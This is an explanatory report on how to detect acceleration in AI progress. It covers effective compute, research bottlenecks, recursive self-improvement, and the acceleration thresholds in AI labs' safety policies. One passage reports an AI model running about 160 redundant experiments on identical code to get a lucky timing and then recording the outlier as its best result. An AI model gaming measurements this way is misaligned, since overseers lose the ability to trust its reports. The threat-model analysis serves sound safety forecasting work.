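# Detecting acceleration in AI progress from the general capability of frontier models

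## What does it mean for AI progress to accelerate?

AI progress accelerates when the capabilities of new models rise faster than they used to. Developers and outside evaluators look for this acceleration in frontier models. A frontier model scores higher than every earlier model, either across the industry or within one company, so a company's frontier model can still score lower than a competitor's. These models are general-purpose, so the same model writes software, answers legal questions and solves mathematics problems. Their general capability is what they can do across many such kinds of task, summarised in one number.

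Most of the interest in acceleration comes from the possibility that each improvement in AI could bring the next one sooner. AI companies use their current models in the research that produces the next ones, so this could happen if the models help enough. Progress can also speed up for more ordinary reasons, such as a larger computing budget or a good idea.

### What makes models better

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they expose it to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, from which it learns a broad range of information. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), and produces a base model. In post-training, developers refine the base model, using less computation and a good deal of human labour. One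 method is reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for outputs they want, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and penalise it for others.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models need more computing power each time someone uses them, but they do much better at mathematics, coding and science. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the developers of all major general-purpose models now train them this way.

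Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that it grows about fivefold a year for the models that use the most. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and it rises with better algorithms and, despite the name, with better data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares two OpenAI models that took the same amount of training compute. The small model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than the much older GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

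Researchers multiply the two quantities together and call the product effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method reaches the old level of capability with a third of the compute, a developer who adopts it has in effect tripled its compute budget. If the budget itself also grows fivefold that year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. The efficiency gain is the less certain of the two factors. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of two to six times a year, while the Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% range from two to fifty. Any of these rates would produce enormous growth over a decade. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, quote an earlier analysis of hundreds of language models in which training compute grew by a factor of ten million and efficiency by about 22,000, for a combined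 factor of roughly 200 billion.

Multiplying the two factors is a simplification, because they interact. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it displaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A developer that only spends more on training can therefore see its measured efficiency rise without any new ideas, which makes it harder to divide the credit for a speed-up between spending and ideas.

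### Level, rate and acceleration

Evaluators measure this growth in the models themselves with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real open-source codebase and bug report, and scores whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. A benchmark is saturated once models score close to 100%, or somewhat lower, since many benchmarks contain faulty questions. SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years, according to *When AI builds itself* by the AI developer Anthropic.

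Benchmark saturation makes the speed of AI progress hard to measure. When models near the maximum score on a benchmark, their scores level off even if the models continue to improve, so progress appears to stop. Evaluators then introduce a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, this makes it impossible to draw a long trend line. One remedy is a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

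Suppose such a scale exists. The scores in the table are invented, and so is the rule that each ten-point increase doubles the length of the longest task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need.

| Year | Company A: best score | Gain over the year | Longest task | Company B: best score | Gain over the year | Longest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 10 min | 100 | – | 10 min |
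| 1 | 110 | 10 | 20 min | 110 | 10 | 20 min |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 40 min | 120 | 10 | 40 min |
| 3 | 130 | 10 | 80 min | 140 | 20 | 160 min |
| 4 | 140 | 10 | 160 min | 160 | 20 | 640 min |

The level of capability is the score, the rate of progress is the gain in score per year, and acceleration is an increase in that rate. Company A sets a record every year but never accelerates. Company B accelerates once, in year 3, when its rate doubles. A third company whose best model scored 170 throughout would have the highest level but a rate of zero. A report of a record score therefore describes the level, and even a large improvement this year is evidence of acceleration only if it is larger than last year's.

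Company A's task lengths, unlike its scores, seem to accelerate, growing by 10 minutes in the first year and by 80 minutes in the fourth. They curve sharply upward on a graph with an ordinary axis but form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up means multiplication by the same factor. A straight line on a logarithmic axis already represents exponential growth in the quantity measured.

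Whether Company A "accelerates" thus depends on the units, and people who argue about AI progress do misunderstand each other on this point. They usually measure capability on a scale that behaves like a logarithm and call it acceleration only when the line bends upward. Epoch AI, for example, offers its own capability index and the logarithm of task length as two such scales. This convention makes sense because effective compute grows multiplicatively. When it grows by the same factor every year, one would expect capability to climb at a roughly steady rate on a logarithmic scale.

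The scenarios for 2030 in Bengio and colleagues follow this distinction. They compare a future in which progress merely continues to Moore's law, under which computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades. The total growth was very large, but its rate stayed constant. They compare a future in which progress accelerates to DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

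Real measurements take the same form. Anthropic cites a trend in which the length of tasks that models can complete used to double every seven months and more recently doubled about every four. Yearly growth therefore rose from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of about 8. Each rate is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the acceleration is the point where the line becomes steeper.

A kink is easier to see in hindsight. At the end of year 3, Company B had made only one large gain, which could have been luck. The writer Benjamin Todd faced this problem in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared two months after an already strong release. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he wrote that it felt like an acceleration but was only one data point, and that it might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

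### The feedback loop

Researchers at an AI company use their best model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this speeds up their work, the next model arrives sooner or turns out better, and it then helps them more than its predecessor did. The extreme form of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. According to Anthropic, no system can do this yet, and it is not inevitable that one ever will.

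A loop of this kind can run without any acceleration. In the economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers can discover each idea only once, and they have already found some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Each further improvement takes more research than the last. Help from AI may only offset this increase, in which case the capability line stays straight even though the loop is running.

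A simplified calculation gives the condition for something more dramatic. Suppose that AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the research done per month. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

- With *r* = 1, the next doubling of total research needs twice as much work, and the work goes twice as fast. It takes exactly as long as the last one did, so growth is exponential and the line is straight.
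- With *r* = 2, the work goes four times as fast. The next doubling takes half as long, the one after that a quarter as long, and the line bends upward.
- With *r* = 0.5, the work goes only 1.4 times as fast. Each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down even with AI doing all of it.

The outcome therefore depends on whether *r* is above or below 1, which nobody knows. Epoch AI notes that published estimates fall on both sides. Tadepalli's central estimate for a closely related quantity is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, which extends well to either side of 1. The calculation also leaves out people, who can slow down the rest of the work as long as they still do part of it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. When Anthropic's engineers began to produce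 far more code with AI, human review of that code became the bottleneck.

Tadepalli also distinguishes a temporary rise in the growth rate from one that sustains itself without added chips or staff. In the table, Company B's gains rise from 10 to 20 and stay there. A tool that made every researcher permanently more productive could cause that one-time increase. With a self-sustaining loop, the gains would be 10, 20, 40 and so on. An observer could not tell the two cases apart at the end of year 3.

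### Why speed is a concern in itself

Faster progress is a problem whether or not a loop causes it. The basic reason is that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Precautions take calendar time; if evaluators need a year to build a new safety test, Company A's models can handle tasks twice as long by the time it is ready, and Company B's, after the kink, can handle tasks four times as long. The more the models improve during that year, the less well the test fits them.

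Defences have the same problem. In the first weeks of an Anthropic programme to secure widely used software, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that the hard part moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. Governments are slower still. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may impose rules that do not work, while waiting for good evidence leaves people exposed. When progress speeds up, AI capabilities advance further during that wait.

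The cause of a speed-up matters a great deal for forecasting, though. A speed-up from one huge investment in chips will fade when spending stops growing, whereas one that feeds on itself might not. An early sign of such a feedback loop would therefore be valuable, and general capability is the obvious place to look for it because developers already test every new model. Some companies have even set thresholds for how much acceleration would count as dramatic. But general capability could mislead them in both directions. Rising research costs can hide a loop that is already running, and an acceleration can have a different cause, as it may have in 2024, when a change of pace that Epoch AI measured roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

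This became a practical question in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading laboratories to slow down together, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. During the same months, Anthropic let METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine benchmark scores for its unreleased models and interview its researchers. This gave outsiders a rare chance to look for acceleration in a frontier developer's own data.

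## Can AI speed up AI research before it matches human researchers?

AI can speed up AI research without matching human researchers, because a research team gains from any tool that does part of its work faster or better. It is harder to tell how large the gain can become and whether it can keep growing. Both depend on how much of the work people still have to do, and on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

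### Substitution and complementarity

One route to acceleration is substitution, in which AI systems learn to do everything that human researchers do at a similar cost, and a company then runs as many copies as its chips allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single frontier developer's chips could then support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

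The other route is complementarity, in which AI makes researchers and chips more productive without replacing the researchers. A model that cannot choose a good research direction may still write a day's worth of code in minutes, run hundreds of experiments overnight, or beat every human at one stage of the work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that AI only somewhat better than an entry-level researcher could seriously accelerate AI research, because it would be fast, cheap and superhuman in narrow areas.

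Claude Mythos Preview had this kind of uneven profile, according to the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic published in April 2026. In one automated test, it made code for training a language model run 52 times faster on average. Anthropic equates a fourfold speed-up on that test with four to eight hours of human work. An outside partner gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it found four of the five key insights, which the testers estimated would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. Yet in ordinary use it once ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a lucky timing, and recorded an outlier as its new best result. Staff complained about its taste in research ideas, its checking of its own work and its handling of vague week-long tasks.

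Complementarity appeared early in proposals for AI safety rules. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, listed "tripwires", meaning capabilities that should oblige a developer to have strong protections in place. An AI would cross his tripwire for AI research if it could do all the work of a top company's research teams at similar total cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress "by any mechanism", compared with the pace of 2022–2024. He added the second condition because he thought models might gain "different, complementary capabilities" instead of matching researchers, and that these could accelerate progress in much the same way. He therefore suggested that developers track their models' performance closely enough to see whether progress was greatly accelerating.

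Karnofsky did not name the capabilities he had in mind. A developer can't write a test for an ability nobody has anticipated, but if the ability speeds up research enough, its effect should appear in the overall trend.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose that one cycle of research takes ten weeks. Coding and running experiments take six of them, and human researchers spend the other four choosing what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 0.6 weeks and the whole cycle takes 4.6 weeks, which is about 2.2 times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the cycle would still take four weeks, so it can't become more than 2.5 times faster.

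The table gives the speed-up of the whole cycle for other values.

| Share of the cycle that AI speeds up | AI part 10 times faster | AI part 100 times faster | AI part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

When AI does 60% of the research cycle, making that part 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster speeds up the whole cycle only a little. Extending AI to another 20% of the work helps far more. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) builds a general model of research on this logic, in which the speed-up depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

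*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% speedup in a key piece of the code used to train Gemini models. This cut total training time by about 1%, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). That piece of code must therefore have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time.

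### When chips are the bottleneck

The ten-week example leaves out compute. A team with ten times as many ideas may have no free chips on which to test them. Economists describe such a situation with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Labour here means thinking done by people or AI systems. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At σ = 0 a team needs them in fixed proportions, so extra labour without extra compute adds nothing. Below 1 the two inputs are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. At 1 the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute.

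At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If labour rises from 1 to 10 while compute stays at 1, output rises from 1 to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. The table shows how much research output rises when compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

The choice of σ changes the result by a factor of about 2.4 for a tenfold increase and by a factor of 15 for a hundredfold increase, so it matters most in the extreme scenarios. The word "complement" can mislead because it is used in two ways. AI that complements researchers speeds up research, but if labour and compute complement each other, a shortage of chips limits research progress however much labour is added.

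Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company buys more of it per employee, and the size of that increase shows how readily the company substitutes compute for labour. Their baseline specification gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes, but an alternative specification gives −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

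The estimates differ because the specifications measure compute in different units. The baseline counts raw calculation, which became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted heavily towards it. The alternative counts experiments near the scale of the company's largest models. Those models kept growing, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, whereas they would have relied more on staff if staff were a good substitute for experiments.

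Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The dataset has only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the frontier-experiments specification, this assumes that the number of experiments a company could run never changed. The baseline estimate also changed when they added training compute to the regression, though it should have stayed the same.

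The disagreement is over how well small experiments predict what will work at full scale. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs but may learn little about frontier models from some small experiments. If AI helped researchers extrapolate from smaller runs, they could do more useful experiments with the same chips.

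Flexibility between research tasks also matters. In Tadepalli's model, the largest possible speed-up is (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)), where h is the human share of the work and σ now measures substitution between tasks. With a human share of 40% and σ = 0, the speed-up is 2.5, as in the ten-week example. With the same share and his baseline σ of 0.61, it is about 10. A team that can do some tasks with almost no effort can do far more of them and rely less on the tasks that remain slow. For instance, it could run many more trials and deliberate less over each one. However, the model doesn't limit compute for experiments, so 10 is optimistic.

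### From productivity to progress

Productivity uplift is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capability improves because researchers use AI. The multiplier is normally much smaller than the uplift, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has the same chips, and bigger training runs would have improved the models anyway.

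In April 2026, Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had caused the upward bend in its own capability trend. It asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. In a February survey on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the median was 2x and the mean 2.5x, according to Todd.

Anthropic judged that an uplift of 4 meant a progress multiplier below 2, and that a multiplier of 2 would take roughly ten times more uplift. Its main reason was that promising ideas need testing at scale, which takes compute. It also followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller or of a different kind than people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

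Greenblatt disputed both the survey and the conversion. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he points out that "4 times" could mean several things:

- Serial speed: the staff have no AI, but they think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast.
- Parallel labour: the company has no AI, but it has four times as many people of the same quality.
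- Current work: without AI, last week's work would have taken four times as long.

Making researchers faster is worth much more than adding researchers, because some work can't be divided among more people. A fourfold speed-up of current work may be worth less than it appears, because people with AI take on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

Greenblatt then worked out what a true fourfold increase in serial speed would do. He models research on algorithms as

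research progress = serial speed^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

which is close to the σ = 1 row of the table above. With compute fixed, 4^0.55 is about 2.15. He credits algorithms with about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs with the rest, which faster staff do not affect. Overall progress is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times its previous rate. A multiplier of 2 would take a serial speed-up of about 5.3.

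To compare the two conversions, one can find the exponent that turns the input into the multiplier in each. This exponent is the percentage by which progress rises when researchers' output rises by 1%. Economists call both this exponent and σ elasticities, but they are different quantities. For Anthropic, an uplift of 40 gives a multiplier of 2, so the exponent is about 0.19. At that exponent, the uplift of 4 gives a multiplier of only 1.3. For Greenblatt, an input of 4 gives a multiplier of 1.75, so the exponent is about 0.40.

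The exponents differ partly because they apply to different inputs, and not only because of disagreement about how research works. Anthropic's input of 4 is an average of what staff reported, while Greenblatt's input is a precisely defined increase in speed. He doubts that a fortyfold increase in serial speed would only double progress. His own formula would give more than fivefold, although he trusts it only for speed increases below about thirtyfold. He accepts that Anthropic's conversion could be fair if the survey mostly captured a general impression.

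His best guess for the actual serial speed-up at Anthropic is about 1.55, which by his formula makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. Todd reaches the same multiplier from a similar figure. He distrusts the survey partly because software engineers in a METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Because Opus 4.6 completed only one-hour tasks with 80% reliability, Todd also infers that it could automate less than half of a researcher's work, in which case the work left to humans would keep the uplift below 2.

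The low estimates of actual uplift seem more plausible than the survey average, but the method for converting any of these figures into a multiplier is poorly supported. Greenblatt chose his exponents by judgement, and he considers values of 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. With those values, a fourfold serial speed-up would give a multiplier of 1.3 or 2.1. Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its estimate.

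### Could one narrow ability be enough?

Anthropic called it "unlikely by default" that Mythos Preview could dramatically accelerate progress through relatively narrow abilities. The company already devotes a great deal of talent and compute to improving its models, so a tool that helps at one stage adds to a very large effort. Anthropic expected dramatic acceleration to require either AI that could replace at least many senior researchers, or specialised abilities that were extreme, consistently useful and in core areas of AI research. It also expected such abilities to be obvious to its staff.

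Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI argues in a post the company published in November 2026 that AI could produce a step change by working on pretraining algorithms alone. He thinks the usual discussion of AI replacing researchers at every stage overlooks this possibility. OpenAI measures pretraining by how well a base model predicts unseen text. Pachocki sees progress on that measure as the main source of surprising new abilities, which developers then draw out with other training.

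If he is right, the bottleneck argument applies only partly to pretraining research. In the ten-week example, AI saves time at some stages, but the other stages limit the overall speedup. A better pretraining algorithm raises the effective compute of every later training run, even if people do everything else no faster than before.

His evidence that AI could soon produce such ideas comes from mathematics. OpenAI had tested its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year, and after it upgraded to a stronger base model, it began to get one groundbreaking result after another. Pachocki says that deep learning researchers have also missed simple insights for years at a time, and that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

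The analogy with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking ideas. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof without training a model, whereas a pretraining idea may need an expensive training run to show that it works at scale. Pachocki grants that deep learning relies more on experiments. In April, Cunningham and Shetty treated pretraining as relatively hard for AI agents for this reason. If near-frontier experiments and labour are as complementary as Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimate implies, a shortage of chips would delay progress even if AI produced many more ideas. If small runs can separate the good ideas from the bad, most of the ideas could be tested without that delay.

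OpenAI's experience so far does not settle the question. Its pretraining results improved much faster in 2026, but Pachocki attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. His position is compatible with Anthropic's exception for extreme abilities in core areas. He and Anthropic differ mainly over how likely such an ability is to appear soon, and the results in mathematics make that possibility harder to dismiss than it was in April.

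### Can a one-time gain become a sustained loop?

An AI agent can run out of improvements that it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, compare the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. If λ is the share of improvements within its reach, then

improvements left = λ × e^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1 − λ) × e^(−human effort)

where effort is spending multiplied by how quickly it finds improvements. With λ = 0.6, agents working alone can reduce the stock of undiscovered improvements from 100% to 40%, and no amount of further agent effort will reduce it more. People then carry on at the same proportional rate as before. The capability trend rises in a step and returns to its old slope.

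Early examples fit this picture. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work for two days on training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but he did not regard them as groundbreaking research. In a public contest to train a model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, two improvements contributed by AI cut the time by about 1% each. Muon, a new training method devised by people, had cut it by 21%.

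However, each new model can solve harder problems. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that AI had solved the easiest open problems and might solve a few more after the next big advance in the models. The results that Pachocki described later in 2026 went far beyond that. If new models arrive often enough, their separate gains add up to a faster rate of progress, which lasts as long as the gains keep coming. This progress becomes self-sustaining only if each generation of models, without human input, improves its successor by more than its predecessor improved it.

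A fixed supply of chips raises the threshold for *r*, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of cumulative research. The threshold is 1 only if doubling AI labour doubles research output. If experiment compute is fixed and σ = 1, with equal weights on labour and compute, doubling AI labour multiplies research output by only about 1.4, and *r* must be above 2. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. Taken at face value, these estimates are above 1 but below 2.

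The outlook for a loop is even worse if σ is below 1, because the compute supply then caps research output. Whitfill and Wu show that explosive growth would then require improvements to become easier to find as algorithms get better. They find this implausible, partly because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. At the other extreme, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI automated all the research, *r* stayed within the range they cite and no other bottleneck appeared.

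In Tadepalli's model, AI can speed up AI research in a sustained loop without full automation if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of AI work that each chip supports both grow fast enough. Both are necessary because the remaining human tasks limit progress if only the work per chip improves, and the company has to spread the same number of AI workers over more tasks if only the share of tasks grows. He estimates from past data that each doubling of the length of task that models can complete automates about 60% of the research work still left to people, so the share of tasks is probably growing fast enough. The work per chip is the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulations.

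Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which makes a loop look easier. It also has no special role for AI that chooses research directions better than the best humans, which could make a loop look harder.

A note by two METR researchers (METR, 2026) lists further ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including data shortages and AI abilities that are too narrowly confined to research. The researchers did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI have not reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

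The time needed to train new models also limits how fast AI progress can accelerate. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach a vertical line only if the time needed for each round of AI improving AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If every new generation needs a run of that length, a company can complete at most about four generations a year, however fast its researchers become. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that better algorithms could progressively shorten the runs. Developers can also improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, without waiting for a new base model, though nobody knows how much improvement this can produce.

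## How much faster must progress become to count as dramatic acceleration?

Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as a baseline rate, and OpenAI when it is five times as fast, while Google DeepMind gives no number. All three companies address the question in voluntary safety policies, which name the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The two thresholds are closer than they look, because OpenAI requires a much shorter period of fast progress. Each company's choice of baseline matters at least as much, since a badly chosen one can hide a speed-up altogether.

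### The three definitions

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects general capability to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such contributions, over at least three model generations.
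- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues. A doubling that comes from more staff or more compute does not count.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. A year at double speed therefore multiplies effective compute by 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

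OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model meets it if it causes a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and if this pace can be sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks for the same improvement in 2024. Three months at the faster pace would produce about three such improvements.

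The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months". The second omission matters a great deal because, at five times the normal rate, three months bring 1.25 years' worth of progress and seven months bring almost three. The essay estimates that about three years' worth of progress would occur before the threshold is met, which it considers far too late.

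It instead proposes a fixed level of capability, a METR time horizon of two months. A model at that level would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. A level is simpler to state than a rate, but this one would be hard to measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that by May 2026 METR's test contained only a few tasks that frontier models could not complete.

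OpenAI's definition may soon change. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September it still used the existing thresholds, and it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework applies when the company has used a model to accelerate AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Two people could disagree about whether the same trend qualifies.

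| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster? | 2 times | 5 times | "substantially" |
| Than what? | The expected rate without AI help, and the fastest past rate without it | Progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
| For how long? | A year | Several months | Not stated |
| Must AI be the cause? | Plausibly, in large part | Yes | Yes |

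### How Anthropic's definition changed

Anthropic introduced its threshold for dramatic acceleration in October 2024, and the forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces the wording. Acceleration was dramatic if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it would in two years at the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at 35 times a year, so the threshold was growth of 35², or roughly 1,000 times, in one year.

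Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gets the 35 by multiplying 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for algorithmic efficiency and 3 for improvements after pretraining. The last factor was an informal estimate, but it raised the threshold ninefold. Without it, the average would be about 12 and the threshold about 140. To apply the definition, Anthropic would also have had to estimate all three factors for the world's leading model, which might belong to a competitor. The threshold was supposed to concern a model's ability to cause acceleration, but the numerical test measured only growth, so a large enough purchase of chips could have met it.

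In February 2026 Anthropic stopped using effective compute and instead asked whether a model could make AI advance as far in one year as it had in two years during 2018–2024. Answering this required forecasting the model's effect on research, and Anthropic did not specify a unit of progress. Readers pointed out that the question could refer to doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) replied in April that it meant capabilities, and called the change a clarification.

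The two readings set very different thresholds, because Anthropic thinks doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40. Under the productivity reading, Mythos Preview would already have crossed the threshold with the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported.

The April version also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate at which capabilities would be improving without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe that rate, so Anthropic now had to estimate it and judge whether automation had caused the difference between it and the actual rate.

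Suppose a company's models normally gain 16 points a year on a capability index. As ideas become harder to find, the gain would fall to 8 points without AI, but AI keeps it at 16. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, even though the trend is a straight line.

Anthropic decided in July that such a case should not count. If other factors are slowing research down, they may go on cancelling out the help from AI, and the trend may simply continue. It therefore added the comparison with the fastest past rate:

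required rate = 2 × the larger of (expected rate without AI, fastest past rate without AI)

In the example, the required rate rises from 16 to 32 points a year. The July version suits Anthropic's stated aim of catching the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and one side of the comparison now comes from a historical record. However, AI could account for half of a company's progress without the company crossing the threshold. If the slowdown from other causes then ended, for instance because a large new supply of chips arrived, the company's progress could speed up abruptly. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

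### A common threshold

Anterola and colleagues looked for a single test that would fit all three policies and could be checked by outsiders. They propose that a model crosses the threshold if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure progress with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

For a company's newest frontier model, *n*, the rate of improvement is

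*r*ₙ = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋₁) / (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁)

where *C* is a model's score, *t* is its release date and *n* − 1 is the company's previous frontier model. The baseline, *r*₀, is the slope of the company's trend during a fixed earlier period. The company crosses the threshold if

*r*ₙ / *r*₀ ≥ 5 and *t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁ ≥ 3 months

A company that releases frontier models every few weeks could never meet the second condition. In that case, one compares the new model with the latest frontier model that is at least three months older.

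If "several months" means three, OpenAI's fivefold rate can produce the doubling that Anthropic's definition requires. A company that runs at five times its normal rate for three months makes 1.25 years of normal progress. If it returns to its normal rate for the next nine months, it adds another 0.75 years, for a total of two years of progress in one year.

More generally, the progress beyond trend is

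extra progress = (multiple − 1) × duration

This puts progress (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 year ahead of trend for OpenAI and (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 year ahead for Anthropic. The result also holds for quantities that grow exponentially. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it grows about 1.7-fold in a normal quarter and 15.6-fold in a quarter at five times the normal rate, which leaves it at 9 times its trend level. A year at double the normal rate multiplies it by 81 instead of 9, which also leaves it at 9 times its trend level.

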